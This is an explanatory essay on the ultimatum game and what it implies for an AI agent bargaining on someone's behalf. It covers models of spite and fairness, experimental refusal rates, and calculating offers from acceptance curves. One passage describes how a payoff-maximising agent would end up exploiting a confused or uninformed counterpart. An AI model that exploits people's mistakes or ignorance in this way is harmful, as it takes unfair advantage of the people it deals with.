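# Should an AI agent reason about a bargaining opponent's irrationality and spite?

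## The ultimatum game and three kinds of refusal

In bargaining, two parties who could both gain from a deal try to settle how to share the gain, as when a buyer and a seller negotiate a price or an employer and a worker negotiate a wage. When an AI agent bargains on someone's behalf, the other side may turn down an offer that would have left it better off, out of anger, a sense of fairness, or a desire to hurt the agent. Human negotiators know this problem well. An agent that ignores it will lose deals, but one that always gives way may teach others that stubbornness gets them better terms.

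Economists study the problem with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, here always $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If she accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If she refuses, both get nothing, and there is no second offer. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first experiment on the game in the late 1970s, with economics students in Cologne. Negotiation teachers now use the game to show how emotion affects a deal.

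### The textbook solution

The standard solution uses backward induction, which works out what the last player will do in every situation and then what the earlier player will choose given those responses. Suppose the proposer divides $10 in whole dollars. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer of $1 or more, because refusing would leave her with nothing. She is indifferent only at $0. The proposer anticipates this, so he offers $1 and keeps $9. If he believes she would also accept $0, he keeps all $10.

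Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, allows offers of any size, down to fractions of a cent, and finds exactly one solution, in which the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts. Refusing only an offer of zero cannot be part of a solution, because the proposer would then have no best offer, since he could halve any positive offer and she would still accept.

Game theorists call this solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best one available at every point in the game, including points the players never reach. A Nash equilibrium requires only that each plan be the best one given the other player's plan. Every split of the $10 meets this weaker test. For example, if the responder plans to refuse anything under $5, the proposer does best to offer $5, and her plan then costs her nothing. Subgame perfection excludes this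 pair of plans because refusing an offer of $2 would cost her $2.

The $1 prediction rests on several assumptions. Each player cares only about their own money. They play once, so a refusal cannot earn a better offer in a later round. Their choices do not affect their reputations. And the proposer knows that the responder is self-interested, since otherwise he could not count on her taking the dollar. People most often mistake the first assumption for a part of game theory itself. Van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) point out in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* that nothing in the axioms of the theory requires selfishness. A player needs consistent preferences over outcomes, and an outcome includes what the other player gets. A single refusal therefore does not show whether the responder cared about something besides her own money or reasoned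 badly.

A best response is the action that gives an agent the most, given what it expects the other to do. Offering $1 is a best response to a responder who accepts anything, but it earns nothing from one who refuses everything under $4, and people often do refuse low offers. Zamir (2000), in *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining*, describes a student in a Jerusalem session who understood backward induction perfectly but did worse than anyone else. The student complained afterwards, visibly upset, that he had earned nothing "because all the other players are stupid". His offers were best responses to the players he thought he should have met. Zamir comments that it may have been rational not to play the textbook solution.

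### One refused $2 offer

Suppose a proposer offers $2, the responder refuses, and both go home with nothing. Many people would call her irrational, but that word covers three largely unrelated possibilities: she may have made a mistake, she may want something besides money, or she may follow a policy of refusing low offers that earns her more because others foresee it. What the proposer should offer next time depends on why she refused.

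In the first case, the responder refused by mistake, because she misread the screen or thought a second round was coming. The proposer learns very little from this refusal and should repeat his low offer. If responders mistakenly refuse one offer in ten, whatever its size, offering $1 earns him $8.10 on average and offering $2 earns him $7.20, so if he changes his offer at all, he should lower it.

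However, people take less care to avoid mistakes that cost them little. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, give the example of a responder who turns down 1 euro out of 10. She loses 1 euro, but if she would have accepted 2, the proposer's misjudgment cost him 8. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning to be imperfect*, argue from the game's payoffs that responders will be "noisier" than proposers, and show that learning under constant noise can then settle on outcomes other than the textbook one. So even a proposer who thinks responders refuse only by mistake may want to offer more so that the responder takes more care. If she mistakenly refuses $1 of $10 four times in ten, but $2 only once in ten, he earns an average of $5.40 by offering $1 and $7.20 by offering $2.

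Mistakes cannot fully explain refusals, though. If responders were selfish and merely error-prone, the lowest offer they would accept should most often be zero, and each higher minimum should be less common than the one before. Akdeniz and van Veelen found that laboratory data do not fit this pattern.

Now suppose that she understood everything and preferred nothing for both to $2 for her and $8 for him. Economists call this preference inequity aversion. In Osborne's model, the responder values a split at her own money minus β times the gap between the two shares, where β measures how much she minds inequality. If β is one half, the $2 offer is worth 2 − ½ × 6 = −1 to her, which is less than the zero she gets by refusing. An offer of $3 is worth 3 − ½ × 4 = 1, so she accepts it.

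Spite, the wish for the other party to get less, can produce the same two answers. A responder who counts each dollar the proposer gets as a 30-cent loss to herself values the $2 offer at −$0.40 and the $3 offer at $0.90, so she rejects the first and accepts the second. But if she already had $7, she would still pay a little to destroy the proposer's $3, while an inequity-averse responder would not, because that would widen the gap. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) adds another non-monetary motive, the moral discomfort people feel when they demand more as responders than they would offer as proposers.

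Under any of these preferences, the proposer should find the smallest share the responder will accept, her acceptance threshold, and offer that. In the example, it is $3 in whole dollars. Osborne notes that a proposer who knew β exactly would never see a refusal, since he would never make an offer she disliked enough to turn down. Refusals of this kind happen because responders differ and the proposer does not know which one he is facing. After each refusal, he should raise his estimate of the threshold.

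The policy reading is that the responder refuses $2 because people make better offers to those who refuse bad ones. Aumann, in *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, distinguishes the best act from the best rule. If someone is offered $20 out of $100 in a single anonymous game, the best act is to take it. The best rule for life in general is "Don't let people kick you in the stomach!", and people apply it even where it does not fit. Osborne describes a similar rule of thumb, which people form in repeated dealings and then apply in the laboratory. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, argues that refusing can be rational even in a single game, provided that the proposer can predict the refusal.

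If the proposer now raises his offer to $5, her policy has worked. She gave up $2 once and gains $3 on every later offer, so she is ahead after one more round, and anyone watching has seen that refusing can raise later offers. If he repeats $2 and she refuses again, he loses another $8 and she loses another $2, but she has less reason to keep refusing. On this reading, her behaviour depends partly on how he responds to it, whereas under the mistake and preference readings he could treat it as fixed.

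A single refusal can be both preference and policy. Aumann lists pride, self-respect, insult and revenge as the mechanisms by which people carry out the rule. A responder in a rage is not calculating anything, yet her capacity for rage may exist because it got her ancestors better offers. No counter-offer will change her temper in the moment, but over a longer period proposers' behavior may affect how much anger they meet.

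### Separating preference from policy

*Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 2002) measures the two separately. Proposers could choose only between an equal split, which the responder could not refuse, and a split of 8 to 2, which she could. The 192 subjects, in Jerusalem and Bonn, played eight rounds and never met the same partner twice. In half the sessions, the proposer learned of each refusal immediately. In the other half, he found out only at the end, so the responder could not teach him anything by refusing.

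When refusals were hidden, responders still turned down 22.5 percent of the 8–2 offers, which cannot be explained as a policy to influence later offers. When refusals were visible, responders turned down 40.6 percent. That rate fell over the session and nearly matched the hidden treatment in the last two rounds, when there were few later offers left to influence. If a taste for open punishment had caused the difference, it should have lasted to the end. Refusals also influenced proposers, who switched to the equal split after 44 percent of refusals but only 11 percent of acceptances. With only six sessions in each treatment, the overall difference in refusal rates is statistically weak (p = 0.09, one-tailed), though the evidence for the decline over time is stronger.

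An 8–2 offer earns the proposer more on average than the certain 5 from an equal split if responders refuse it less than 37.5 percent of the time. It averaged 6.20 when refusals were hidden and 4.75 when they were visible, so it was the better choice only when they were hidden. Yet proposers chose the equal split more often when refusals were hidden. Abbink and colleagues suggest that proposers played safe because they could not test the responders.

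### Outside options, accommodating and exploiting

Before a proposer attributes a refusal to any kind of irrationality, he should check the responder's outside option, which is what she gets if the two reach no agreement. In the basic game, the outside option is zero for both players. If the responder can collect $3 elsewhere by walking away, turning down $2 is in her self-interest, and the textbook offer rises to $4, the lowest whole-dollar amount that beats her alternative. A proposer who does not know about the $3 may mistake her for a spiteful person.

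Some responders also err in the other direction, by accepting too little. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) reanalyses ultimatum games by Binmore and others in which refusal paid each side a fixed amount. In one version, the responder got 60 by refusing and the proposer's rational demand was 40, which is about what most proposers asked for. Several responders accepted demands that left them with less than they would have got by refusing.

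A proposer who can predict a responder's behaviour may use the prediction to accommodate her or to exploit her. If he offers $3 because she would refuse $2, he accommodates her by giving more than a purely self-interested opponent would need. He exploits her if he demands 50 because she tends to overlook her guaranteed 60, since he is using her predicted mistake to take more than a clear-headed opponent would concede. A proposer can also exploit a responder's ignorance. Zamir describes an experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser in which the players divided 100 points whose cash value could differ between them. A responder who did not know what the proposer's points were worth might accept an equal split of points that was far from equal in money, and proposers offered less whenever they thought the responder would still accept.

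In both cases, the agent predicts the response to each possible offer and picks the offer that earns the most. An agent built to do this will accommodate tough opponents and exploit confused ones without being told to do either, which is a reason to distinguish between "accommodate" and "exploit".

### The same problem in a used-car sale

Many real bargains have the same structure as the $10 game. Yudkowsky's example is a used car that is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $3,000 difference is the amount they are dividing. A buyer who credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the seller $300 of it, equivalent to $1 out of $10. A final price of $5,600 corresponds to the $2 offer. If the seller refuses, she keeps the car, the buyer keeps his money, and neither gets any of the $3,000 gain.

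She may have misjudged what the car is worth, she may find the price insulting, or she may want the town to know that she does not sell cheap. Or another buyer may have promised her $6,000, which raises her outside option above the $5,600 offer and shrinks the pie to $2,000.

Real sales have counter-offers, and sellers have reputations, so a sale most resembles the ultimatum game at the last offer, when one side has to accept or refuse. EconPort's *Ultimatum Game*, an entry in an online economics handbook, gives similar examples, which are a company's final contract offer to a union that can strike, the last round of trade talks, and the closing price at a car dealer's. The resemblance also depends on having no rivals. Zamir reports a version run in four countries, with nine proposers competing for one responder, in which the responder took the whole sum in every session.

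Suppose an agent can make one offer, for a car or on how to split $10, and can estimate how likely the other side is to accept each possible amount. Should it use that estimate, or offer the minimum and treat refusals as the other side's problem? If it uses the estimate, should it only best-respond, making the offer that earns the most given the refusals it predicts, or should it also consider how its way of responding to refusals affects how many people refuse?

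## Why people turn down unfair offers

An agent can predict refusals only if they follow a pattern. Experiments since the 1970s show that they do, although it is much easier to establish which offers people refuse than why.

### How often people refuse

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, had 21 pairs of students divide between 4 and 10 German marks. *Bargaining experiments*, a set of lecture slides by Falk, gives the average offer as 37 percent of the money, and seven of the 21 proposers offered half. One responder gave up 1.20 marks rather than let the proposer keep the other 2.80. A week later, when the students had some experience of the game, the average offer fell to 32 percent, and responders still refused five of the 21 offers.

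Later experiments mostly agree. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. It left out games for hypothetical money and games that restricted proposers to a few possible splits. The median amount to split was $10. Proposers offered 40.4 percent on average, and responders refused 16.2 percent of offers.

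That refusal rate understates the risk of a low offer, because most proposers had already raised their offers to avoid refusal. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 percent, but that acceptance falls towards zero quite quickly below 20 percent. Proposers seem to know this. *Other-Regarding Preferences* (Cooper and Kagel, 2013) describes an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues that compared the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the second player cannot refuse. The most common offer fell from half the money in the ultimatum game to nothing in the dictator game.

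Refusal rates also depend on how experimenters ask for a decision. In some studies, responders state which offers they would accept before they see the actual one. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that this raises the refusal rate by about 13 percentage points. An agent that learned its opponents' thresholds from such statements would overestimate how often people refuse actual offers.

Refusals also vary from place to place, more than offers do. Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant regional differences in offers, but responders in Asia refused more often than those in the United States. The contrast is sharper in small-scale societies. In the results Falk tabulates, the Tsimané of Bolivia refused none of 70 offers, while the Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused 10 of 25, although the average offers were almost the same, at 37 and 38 percent.

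People refuse low offers less often when more money is at stake, but some still refuse. Slonim and Roth tested this in Slovakia by having subjects divide sums ranging from 60 to 1,500 crowns. Subjects played ten rounds and were paid for one chosen at random. According to Cooper and Kagel, the average offer hardly changed, from 45 percent of the smallest sum to 43 percent of the largest. The refusal rate fell from 26 to 14 percent for offers below half, and from 40 to 17 percent for offers of 40 percent or less.

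Andersen and colleagues varied the stakes by a factor of a thousand. They worded the instructions to encourage low offers so that they would have enough to study. At the highest stakes, more than three quarters of proposers offered less than 20 percent, and responders refused only one offer in 24. Enough money can evidently overcome most people's objection to a bad split. At more ordinary stakes, though, the share matters much more than the amount. In the data of Oosterbeek and colleagues, enlarging an average pie by 48 percent reduced refusals only as much as raising the responder's share by one percentage point. The average pie was $37, so for a responder offered 40 percent, the larger pie adds about $7 and the larger share adds 37 cents.

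### Inequity aversion and spite

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the best-known model of this concern with shares in 1999. As Fehr and Schmidt later explained, they wanted to solve a puzzle: most people behave very selfishly in some experiments, such as competitive markets, and rather fairly in others, such as two-person bargaining. In their theory, a player with x dollars, facing another player with y dollars, values the outcome at

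x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0).

The first penalty applies when she has less than the other player and the second when she has more, and a and b measure how much she dislikes each. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is no larger than a and smaller than 1, so nobody would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead. The formula also accounts for selfish behaviour in markets. In the game with nine competing proposers, one who holds back cannot make the result more equal, because a rival will make the deal anyway.

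The acceptance threshold follows in a few steps. Suppose the proposer offers a share s that is less than half the pie. He keeps 1 − s, so the gap between them is 1 − 2s, and accepting is worth s − a(1 − 2s) to her. Refusing is worth zero, since both then have nothing and there is no gap. She accepts if

s − a(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, or s(1 + 2a) ≥ a, which gives s ≥ a/(1 + 2a).

If a is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/2, or 25 percent. She would refuse $2 out of $10 and accept $3, like the responder in Osborne's example. The threshold rises with a but never reaches 50 percent.

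A purely spiteful responder loses t for each dollar the proposer gets, whatever her own share. An offer of a share s is worth s − t(1 − s) to her, so she accepts if s ≥ t/(1 + t). If t is 0.5, her threshold is about 33 percent. She refuses $3 out of $10 because she objects to the whole $7 that the proposer keeps. The inequity-averse responder with the same parameter value, who objects only to the $4 difference, accepts.

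| Value of a or t | Threshold with inequity aversion | Threshold with spite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 67% |

When t is above 1, the two theories predict different responses to an equal split. A responder with t = 1.5 values an equal split of $10 at 5 − 1.5 × 5 = −$2.50, so she refuses it, and she will not take less than $6. An inequity-averse responder always accepts an equal split because there is no gap, so she values it at the full $5, however large her a.

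For offers below one half, however, an observer cannot distinguish the two theories by what the responder accepts and refuses. When she has less than the proposer, the Fehr–Schmidt value is x − a(y − x), which equals (1 + a) times [x − (a/(1 + a))y]. Multiplying by a positive number does not change her preferences, so she makes the same choices as a spiteful responder with t = a/(1 + a). For example, inequity aversion with a = 0.5 and spite with t = 1/3 both give a threshold of 25 percent. To distinguish the theories, an observer has to see what she does when she has at least as much as the other player.

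Neither formula fits all refusals. Both thresholds are shares of the pie, so they should be the same for $10 and for $10,000, yet refusals of low offers became rarer in Slovakia as the stakes rose. Güth and Kocher also note that a few responders refuse offers above one half. Inequity aversion with b below 1 never leads to such refusals, and a spiteful responder who refuses $7 should refuse $5 too, so anyone who accepts $5 but refuses $7 has some other reason.

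People do not always treat an equal split as the fair one. Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, and proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did. Hardly anyone then split the money equally, and responders typically got about a third. In the ordinary experiment, the money is a windfall for both players, so an equal split is the obvious standard. In a real sale, the two sides may disagree about what each has put in, and so about which price is fair.

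### What the proposer could have offered instead

Both formulas depend only on who ends up with what. But people may also refuse $2 because of what the offer seems to reveal about the proposer. Blount tested this by giving some responders offers that a computer had drawn at random. Cooper and Kagel report that these responders would accept less than those whose offers came from the proposer.

In another of Blount's treatments, a disinterested third person chose the split. Responders demanded about as much as they did from a proposer acting for himself, even though the proposer would lose money from a refusal without having chosen the split. So a wish to punish greed cannot fully explain refusals. The setting also made a large difference. When subjects knew beforehand that they would be responders and saw the distribution of offers, the share willing to accept $1 or less from a proposer rose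 from somewhat under 35 percent to over 60 percent.

Matthew Rabin's 1993 model formalizes intentions by measuring how kind the proposer is to the responder. It compares what he gives her with an equitable payoff, halfway between the most and the least he could have given her without wasting money. It then divides the difference by the range of what he could have given her, which puts kindness on a common scale. A player in this model gains by being kind to someone who is kind and unkind to someone who is not.

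Suppose a proposer offers an 8–2 split, with $2 for the responder, and expects her to accept. If his only alternative was 5–5, he could have given her $2 or $5, so the equitable payoff is $3.50 and his kindness is (2 − 3.5)/3 = −0.5. If his only alternative was to keep all $10, the equitable payoff is $1 and his kindness is (2 − 1)/2 = +0.5. If he had no alternative, his kindness is zero. The responder gets $2 in every case, but she has a reason to retaliate only in the first.

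This model limits how large kindness can be but not how large the sums of money can be, so refusals should disappear once the stakes are high enough, as they nearly did in the experiment by Andersen and colleagues. The model is harder to use than the Fehr–Schmidt formula because an offer's kindness depends on what the proposer thought the responder would do. The responder therefore has to guess the proposer's beliefs before she can judge his offer. Cooper and Kagel add that the model can produce implausible equilibria when one player moves after the other. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger fixed this by letting players revise their beliefs after each move.

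In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher kept the 8–2 offer the same and varied what else the proposer could have chosen. The refusal rate changed with the alternatives. Neither inequity aversion nor spite can explain that change, since the payoffs from accepting and from refusing stayed the same. The researchers also concluded that intentions alone do not explain the results, because some responders refused 8–2 even when the proposer had no choice. The models that matched the results combined a concern for intentions with a concern for how the money is divided.

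In the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, proposers could always have chosen the equal split, so every 8–2 offer was a visible choice to be unfair. An agent should not assume from the hidden refusals in that experiment that people would refuse the same split as often from someone who could not have offered more.

Economists have not settled how to combine the two concerns. In *Reciprocity Models Revisited*, Hinz and Nicklisch (2015) tested two established models of reciprocity in twelve small ultimatum games with nearly 500 people online, and found major differences between the models' predictions and what people did. Cooper and Kagel doubt that anyone will soon find a single workable model that explains all the experiments. This is a reason for a bargaining agent to rely on observed acceptance rates from similar situations before any one formula.

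### When a refusal cannot hurt the proposer

Bolton and Zwick (1995) removed the responder's power to punish. In their impunity game, a responder who refuses gets nothing, but the proposer keeps the share he assigned himself. An inequity-averse responder should now accept $2 out of $10, since refusing would widen the gap between the two players from $6 to $8. A spiteful responder should accept too, because the proposer gets $8 either way. Someone who still refuses must want something else, perhaps to keep her self-respect or express disapproval.

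Bolton and Zwick mainly wanted to know why proposers offer so much. According to Falk, every offer in the last five rounds of their impunity game was the one textbook theory predicts. Bolton and Zwick also ran the ordinary ultimatum game with and without the experimenter being able to see who had made which offer, and found little difference. Proposers had evidently raised their offers because they feared refusal, not because they wanted to look generous to the experimenter. The result is more informative about proposers than about responders, but it shows that proposers expected responders to use their power to punish.

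### Fair and spiteful refusers

Fairness and spite lead to the same refusals when the responder is behind. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) therefore also examines how the same people behave when they are ahead. Each subject stated which splits of €20 they would accept as a responder and, in a separate dictator game, decided how much of €20 to give away. One study used a representative sample of 754 adults from one city, visited at home, and the other used 623 first-year students in a laboratory. One subject in ten was paid.

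Brañas-Garza and colleagues treat it as a clear sign of spite when someone refuses unequal offers but gives nothing in a dictator game, where one player alone decides how to split the money. A fair-minded person would be expected to refuse unequal offers but split the money equally as dictator, and a selfish person to give nothing as dictator but accept any positive offer.

In the city sample, 45 percent of people refused every offer below half, compared with 19 percent of the students. Refusing even €8 out of €20 takes a strong preference. An inequity-averse responder must put a weight a above 2 on the gap between the two payoffs, and a spiteful one must put a weight t above two thirds on the proposer's payoff. Among the people who refused all unequal offers, 70 percent in the city and 72 percent in the laboratory split the money equally when they played as dictators, while 17 and 15 percent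 gave nothing. People who gave nothing were about as likely to refuse unequal offers as those who gave half, and both groups refused more often than people who gave an amount in between.

However, the test may overcount spite. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a dictator who gives away $1 loses $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so giving is worthwhile only if b is above one half. A person with a large a and a small b hates being behind but hardly minds being ahead. She would refuse €8 as a responder and give nothing as a dictator, but she would not pay to hurt someone who already had less than she did. Her motive may be better described as envy than spite, and the dictator game cannot distinguish between them.

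*Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* uses a different test and classes many more people as spiteful. Of 453 participants who played for Japanese yen, 263 refused at least one unfair offer. As a group, these refusers were no more prosocial in other games than the participants who refused none. But 144 of them also paid to punish in a third-party punishment game, where an onlooker can penalise someone for treating another person unfairly, and these 144 were clearly more prosocial than average. The study classes the other 119, or 45 percent of the refusers, as spiteful because they punished only on their own behalf.

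That figure is almost three times the one from Brañas-Garza and colleagues, though the different tests could explain much of the gap. Someone who refuses a bad offer but doesn't pay to defend a stranger may be spiteful, or may just dislike getting less than others. Both studies show that people who refuse the same offers can behave very differently in other situations, but neither supports a precise estimate of how many refusers are spiteful.

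### What an observer can learn from one refusal

Suppose a responder refuses $2 out of $10, and the proposer knows that she understood the game, had no outside option and was not trying to influence later offers. He can conclude that her threshold in this situation is above 20 percent. He cannot tell whether she is inequity-averse with an a above one third or spiteful with a t above one quarter, because either would make her refuse. He also cannot tell whether she would have accepted the same $2 from a computer or from a person who could not have offered more.

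A proposer who has to guess why someone refused can start from how common each motive is. Among people who refused low offers in the two studies by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, between four and five split money equally for each one who gave nothing, so fairness is a better first guess than spite for someone from a similar population. The ratio may well be different elsewhere, and a single refusal of $2 does little to change the guess.

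Some refusals are more informative about the responder's motive. If she turns down an even split of $5 each under the same conditions, inequity aversion cannot be the reason, and spite becomes much more plausible. If she refuses $2 when the proposer clearly could not have offered anything else, she is not just responding to his intentions. If she refuses when he will keep his $8 anyway, her reason cannot be to take money from him.

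To choose his next offer in the same game, the proposer mostly needs to know the lowest amount the responder will accept, and he can estimate that without knowing her motive. The motive matters more if he can change something besides the amount. For example, if he can prove that his only alternative was to offer her nothing, a responder who took the $2 as a deliberate insult may accept it. One who objects to the $6 gap, or to his having $8 at all, still has the same reason to refuse.

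## Choosing an offer from predicted refusals

A proposer who meets a stranger does not know her acceptance threshold, but he may know how often people like her accept each offer. Those probabilities, one for each size of offer, make up an acceptance curve. If p(x) is the probability that she accepts x dollars out of $10, his average earnings from that offer are

p(x) × (10 − x).

He calculates this for every possible offer and chooses the one with the highest result. If he had an outside option worth d dollars, he would add (1 − p(x)) × d to each result, and he would lose less from a refusal.

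### The calculation with real acceptance rates

Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, measured an acceptance curve for a $10 pie. They showed 306 students at a Californian university 20 offers, four at each whole-dollar amount from $1 to $5, and told them each offer came from a different earlier participant. The students knew that some of them would be chosen at random to get the money. They also took a 17-question reflection test whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10 cents first.

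Yudkowsky uses these acceptance rates to work out what a proposer would earn. He also reads the rates for the 96 students with the highest test scores off the paper's graph, so those figures are approximate.

| Offer | Acceptance, all students | Proposer's average | Acceptance, high scorers | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
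| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |

The best offer is $5 against the whole group and $4 against the high scorers. The textbook offer of $1 earns the least against the whole group. Offering $4 instead of $5 raises the proposer's share from $5 to $6, so the lower offer earns more on average if people accept it more than five sixths (83 percent) as often. The whole group accepted $4 about 82 percent as often as $5, and the high scorers accepted it 93 percent as often.

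The 6-cent advantage of the equal split is too small to rely on, because students varied enough in how they answered the $4 offers that the $4.74 has a standard error of about 12 cents. If the proposer could get $3 elsewhere after a refusal, offering $4 would be better. He would average $5.37, compared with $4.92 from offering $5.

The proposer will rarely know a stranger's test score, and knowing it would not help him much in predicting a refusal. Calvillo and Burgeno found that reflection explained only about 2 percent of the variation in people's decisions. The score can still change the best offer because the expected payoffs from offering $4 and $5 are so close.

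### Measuring the curve

In another experiment, Calvillo and Burgeno gave 184 students from the same pool a single offer of $2, and 54.3 percent accepted it, twice the rate among the students who answered 20 offers. At the higher rate, a $2 offer earns the proposer $4.34 on average instead of $2.16. The students who saw 20 offers could compare $2 with the equal splits in the same list, which may have made it look worse. An agent that will make one offer to each person should therefore prefer data from people who received one offer.

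Calvillo and Burgeno also warn that people refuse hypothetical offers more often than real ones. Since only some of the students were paid, the study's acceptance rates may be too low for a bargain in which everyone's money is at stake.

Curves also differ between groups of people. In *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (2011), De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues had 403 psychology students in Belgium respond to splits of €10. The students accepted €1 in 11 percent of cases, €2 in 17 percent, €3 in 45 percent and €5 in 98 percent. The equal split earns a proposer €4.90 on average, far more than the other three offers. The experiment did not include an offer of €4, which would have earned more if over 82 percent of the students had accepted it.

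An agent can fill such gaps by fitting a smooth curve to the rates it has. The usual choice is the logit quantal-response model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(λu), where u is what the action is worth to the player and λ measures how reliably she picks better actions. As λ approaches zero, her choices become random, and as λ grows, they approach a best response.

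A responder has two actions. Refusing is worth 0 to her, and accepting is worth u, so she accepts with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λu)).

If she cares only about money, u equals the offer x, and she accepts any positive offer with probability above one half, whatever the value of λ. But Calvillo and Burgeno's students accepted $1 only 20 percent of the time, so u must be negative for low offers. A simple version is u = x − m, where m is the offer that people accept half the time. The inequity-averse and spiteful preferences in the previous section would also work.

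Fitting the simple version to the five rates gives an m of about $2.80 and a λ of about 1.05. The fitted curve predicts acceptance of 13, 30, 55, 78 and 91 percent for offers of $1 to $5. The proposer's expected earnings are then $4.67 from offering $4 and $4.55 from offering $5, which reverses their order in the raw data. The curve also overstates acceptance of $3 by ten percentage points, because actual acceptance rises more sharply between $3 and $4 than the formula allows. When the best two offers are this close, the choice of formula can determine which one looks better, and the agent would do better to collect more data on those two offers than to trust the fit.

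The agent must also use the refusal rate for each offer instead of a single average. A proposer who applied the 16 percent average from Oosterbeek and colleagues to every offer would offer $1 and expect to average about $7.54, but would average only $1.80 against Calvillo and Burgeno's students. Milec and colleagues prove that a similar mistake in other games can leave an agent worse off than if it had assumed a perfectly rational opponent. The mistake is to best-respond to an error-prone opponent's current behaviour without considering how that behaviour will change in response. Finding the best offer is easy in the $10 game, because the agent only has to compare a few. For large games with hidden information, Milec and colleagues show that finding the best strategy against an error-prone opponent is computationally intractable in general.

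### Population data and one person's history

A 45 percent acceptance rate for a $3 offer could mean that everyone accepts it about half the time, or that 45 percent of people always accept it and the rest never do. The proposer's best first offer to a stranger is the same in both cases. But if people differ from each other and each behaves consistently, he can learn a lot from a person's past behavior.

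The students in Calvillo and Burgeno's larger experiment were quite consistent in how they responded to four offers of $1. The standard deviation of their individual acceptance rates was 0.38. It would have been about 0.20 if every student had had the same 20 percent chance of accepting each offer, and 0.40 if each student had given the same answer all four times.

Suppose each responder has a fixed threshold. Going by the rates in the table, 20 percent of people would accept $1, another 7 percent need at least $2, 18 percent need $3, 34 percent need $4, 17 percent need $5, and 4 percent would refuse $5. The proposer has seen this responder accept $3 from someone else, so her threshold is $3 or less, and he can offer $3 and keep $7. If he offered $2, she would accept with a probability of 27/45, or 60 percent, and he would earn $4.80 on average instead of $7.

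If he has instead seen her refuse $3, her threshold must be higher, as it is for 55 percent of the population. Of these people, 34/55 would accept $4, so he keeps $3.71 on average, and 51/55 would accept $5, so he keeps $4.64. The equal split, which was level with $4 for a stranger, is now clearly better. His best offer is therefore $3 if he saw her accept $3 and $5 if he saw her refuse it, assuming that she did not choose her earlier answer to influence later proposers.

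An agent with no history with its opponent has to start from population data, such as 1,000 one-shot games collected by Lin and colleagues. *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making* (2024) plots the acceptance rates from these games, which rise with the size of the offer up to an equal split. Researchers have also tried to generate such data with language models. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), the largest model tested produced a curve close to those from human studies. It almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted offers of 10 percent or less. The smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at the same rate, so an agent that relied on them would always make the lowest possible offer.

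### Offers slightly too low and slightly too high

A proposer who offers more than the responder's threshold loses only the excess, but if he offers less, he loses the whole deal. For example, if her threshold is $4, offering $5 costs him $1, while offering $3 costs him the $6 he would have kept by offering $4.

Averaging over many responders reduces the difference, since some will accept the lower offer. For the high scorers in the table, whose best offer is $4, offering $5 costs the proposer 57 cents and offering $3 costs $1.95. The loss depends on how steeply acceptance falls as offers get lower. In the full group, lowering the offer from $5 to $4 costs almost nothing, but lowering it from $4 to $3 costs $1.59, because acceptance falls from 79 to 45 percent.

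For this reason, the best offer is often higher than the agent's best guess at the threshold. Suppose thresholds of $3, $4 and $5 are equally likely. An offer of $4, the average threshold, fails a third of the time and earns the proposer $4 on average, while an offer of $5 always succeeds and earns $5. A proposer who knew each responder's threshold would average $6, so that information is worth $1 per game.

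### A contract game with customers who make mistakes

Haim, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Human–computer negotiation in a three player market setting*, tested whether an agent earns more from people when it takes their irrationality into account. They recruited 500 students: 208 in Israel, 149 in the Boston area and 143 in Beijing. Each student got $12, whatever their score.

The game has one customer and two competing service providers. The customer moves a piece across a board of coloured squares, and each step uses up a chip of the matching colour. Each provider has a goal square. If the customer reaches one, she and that provider each get 150 points. Each chip a player has left at the end is worth 5 points. The customer starts with 24 chips, enough to reach either goal without help, and each provider starts with 40.

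In each round, the players first negotiate over exchanging chips, and then the customer may move. The providers and the customer alternate in making proposals. The game ends when the customer reaches a goal or goes two rounds without moving. A provider's best proposal is to offer her a larger number of its own chips for the ones she would need to reach its rival. After that trade, she can earn the 150 points only at that provider's goal.

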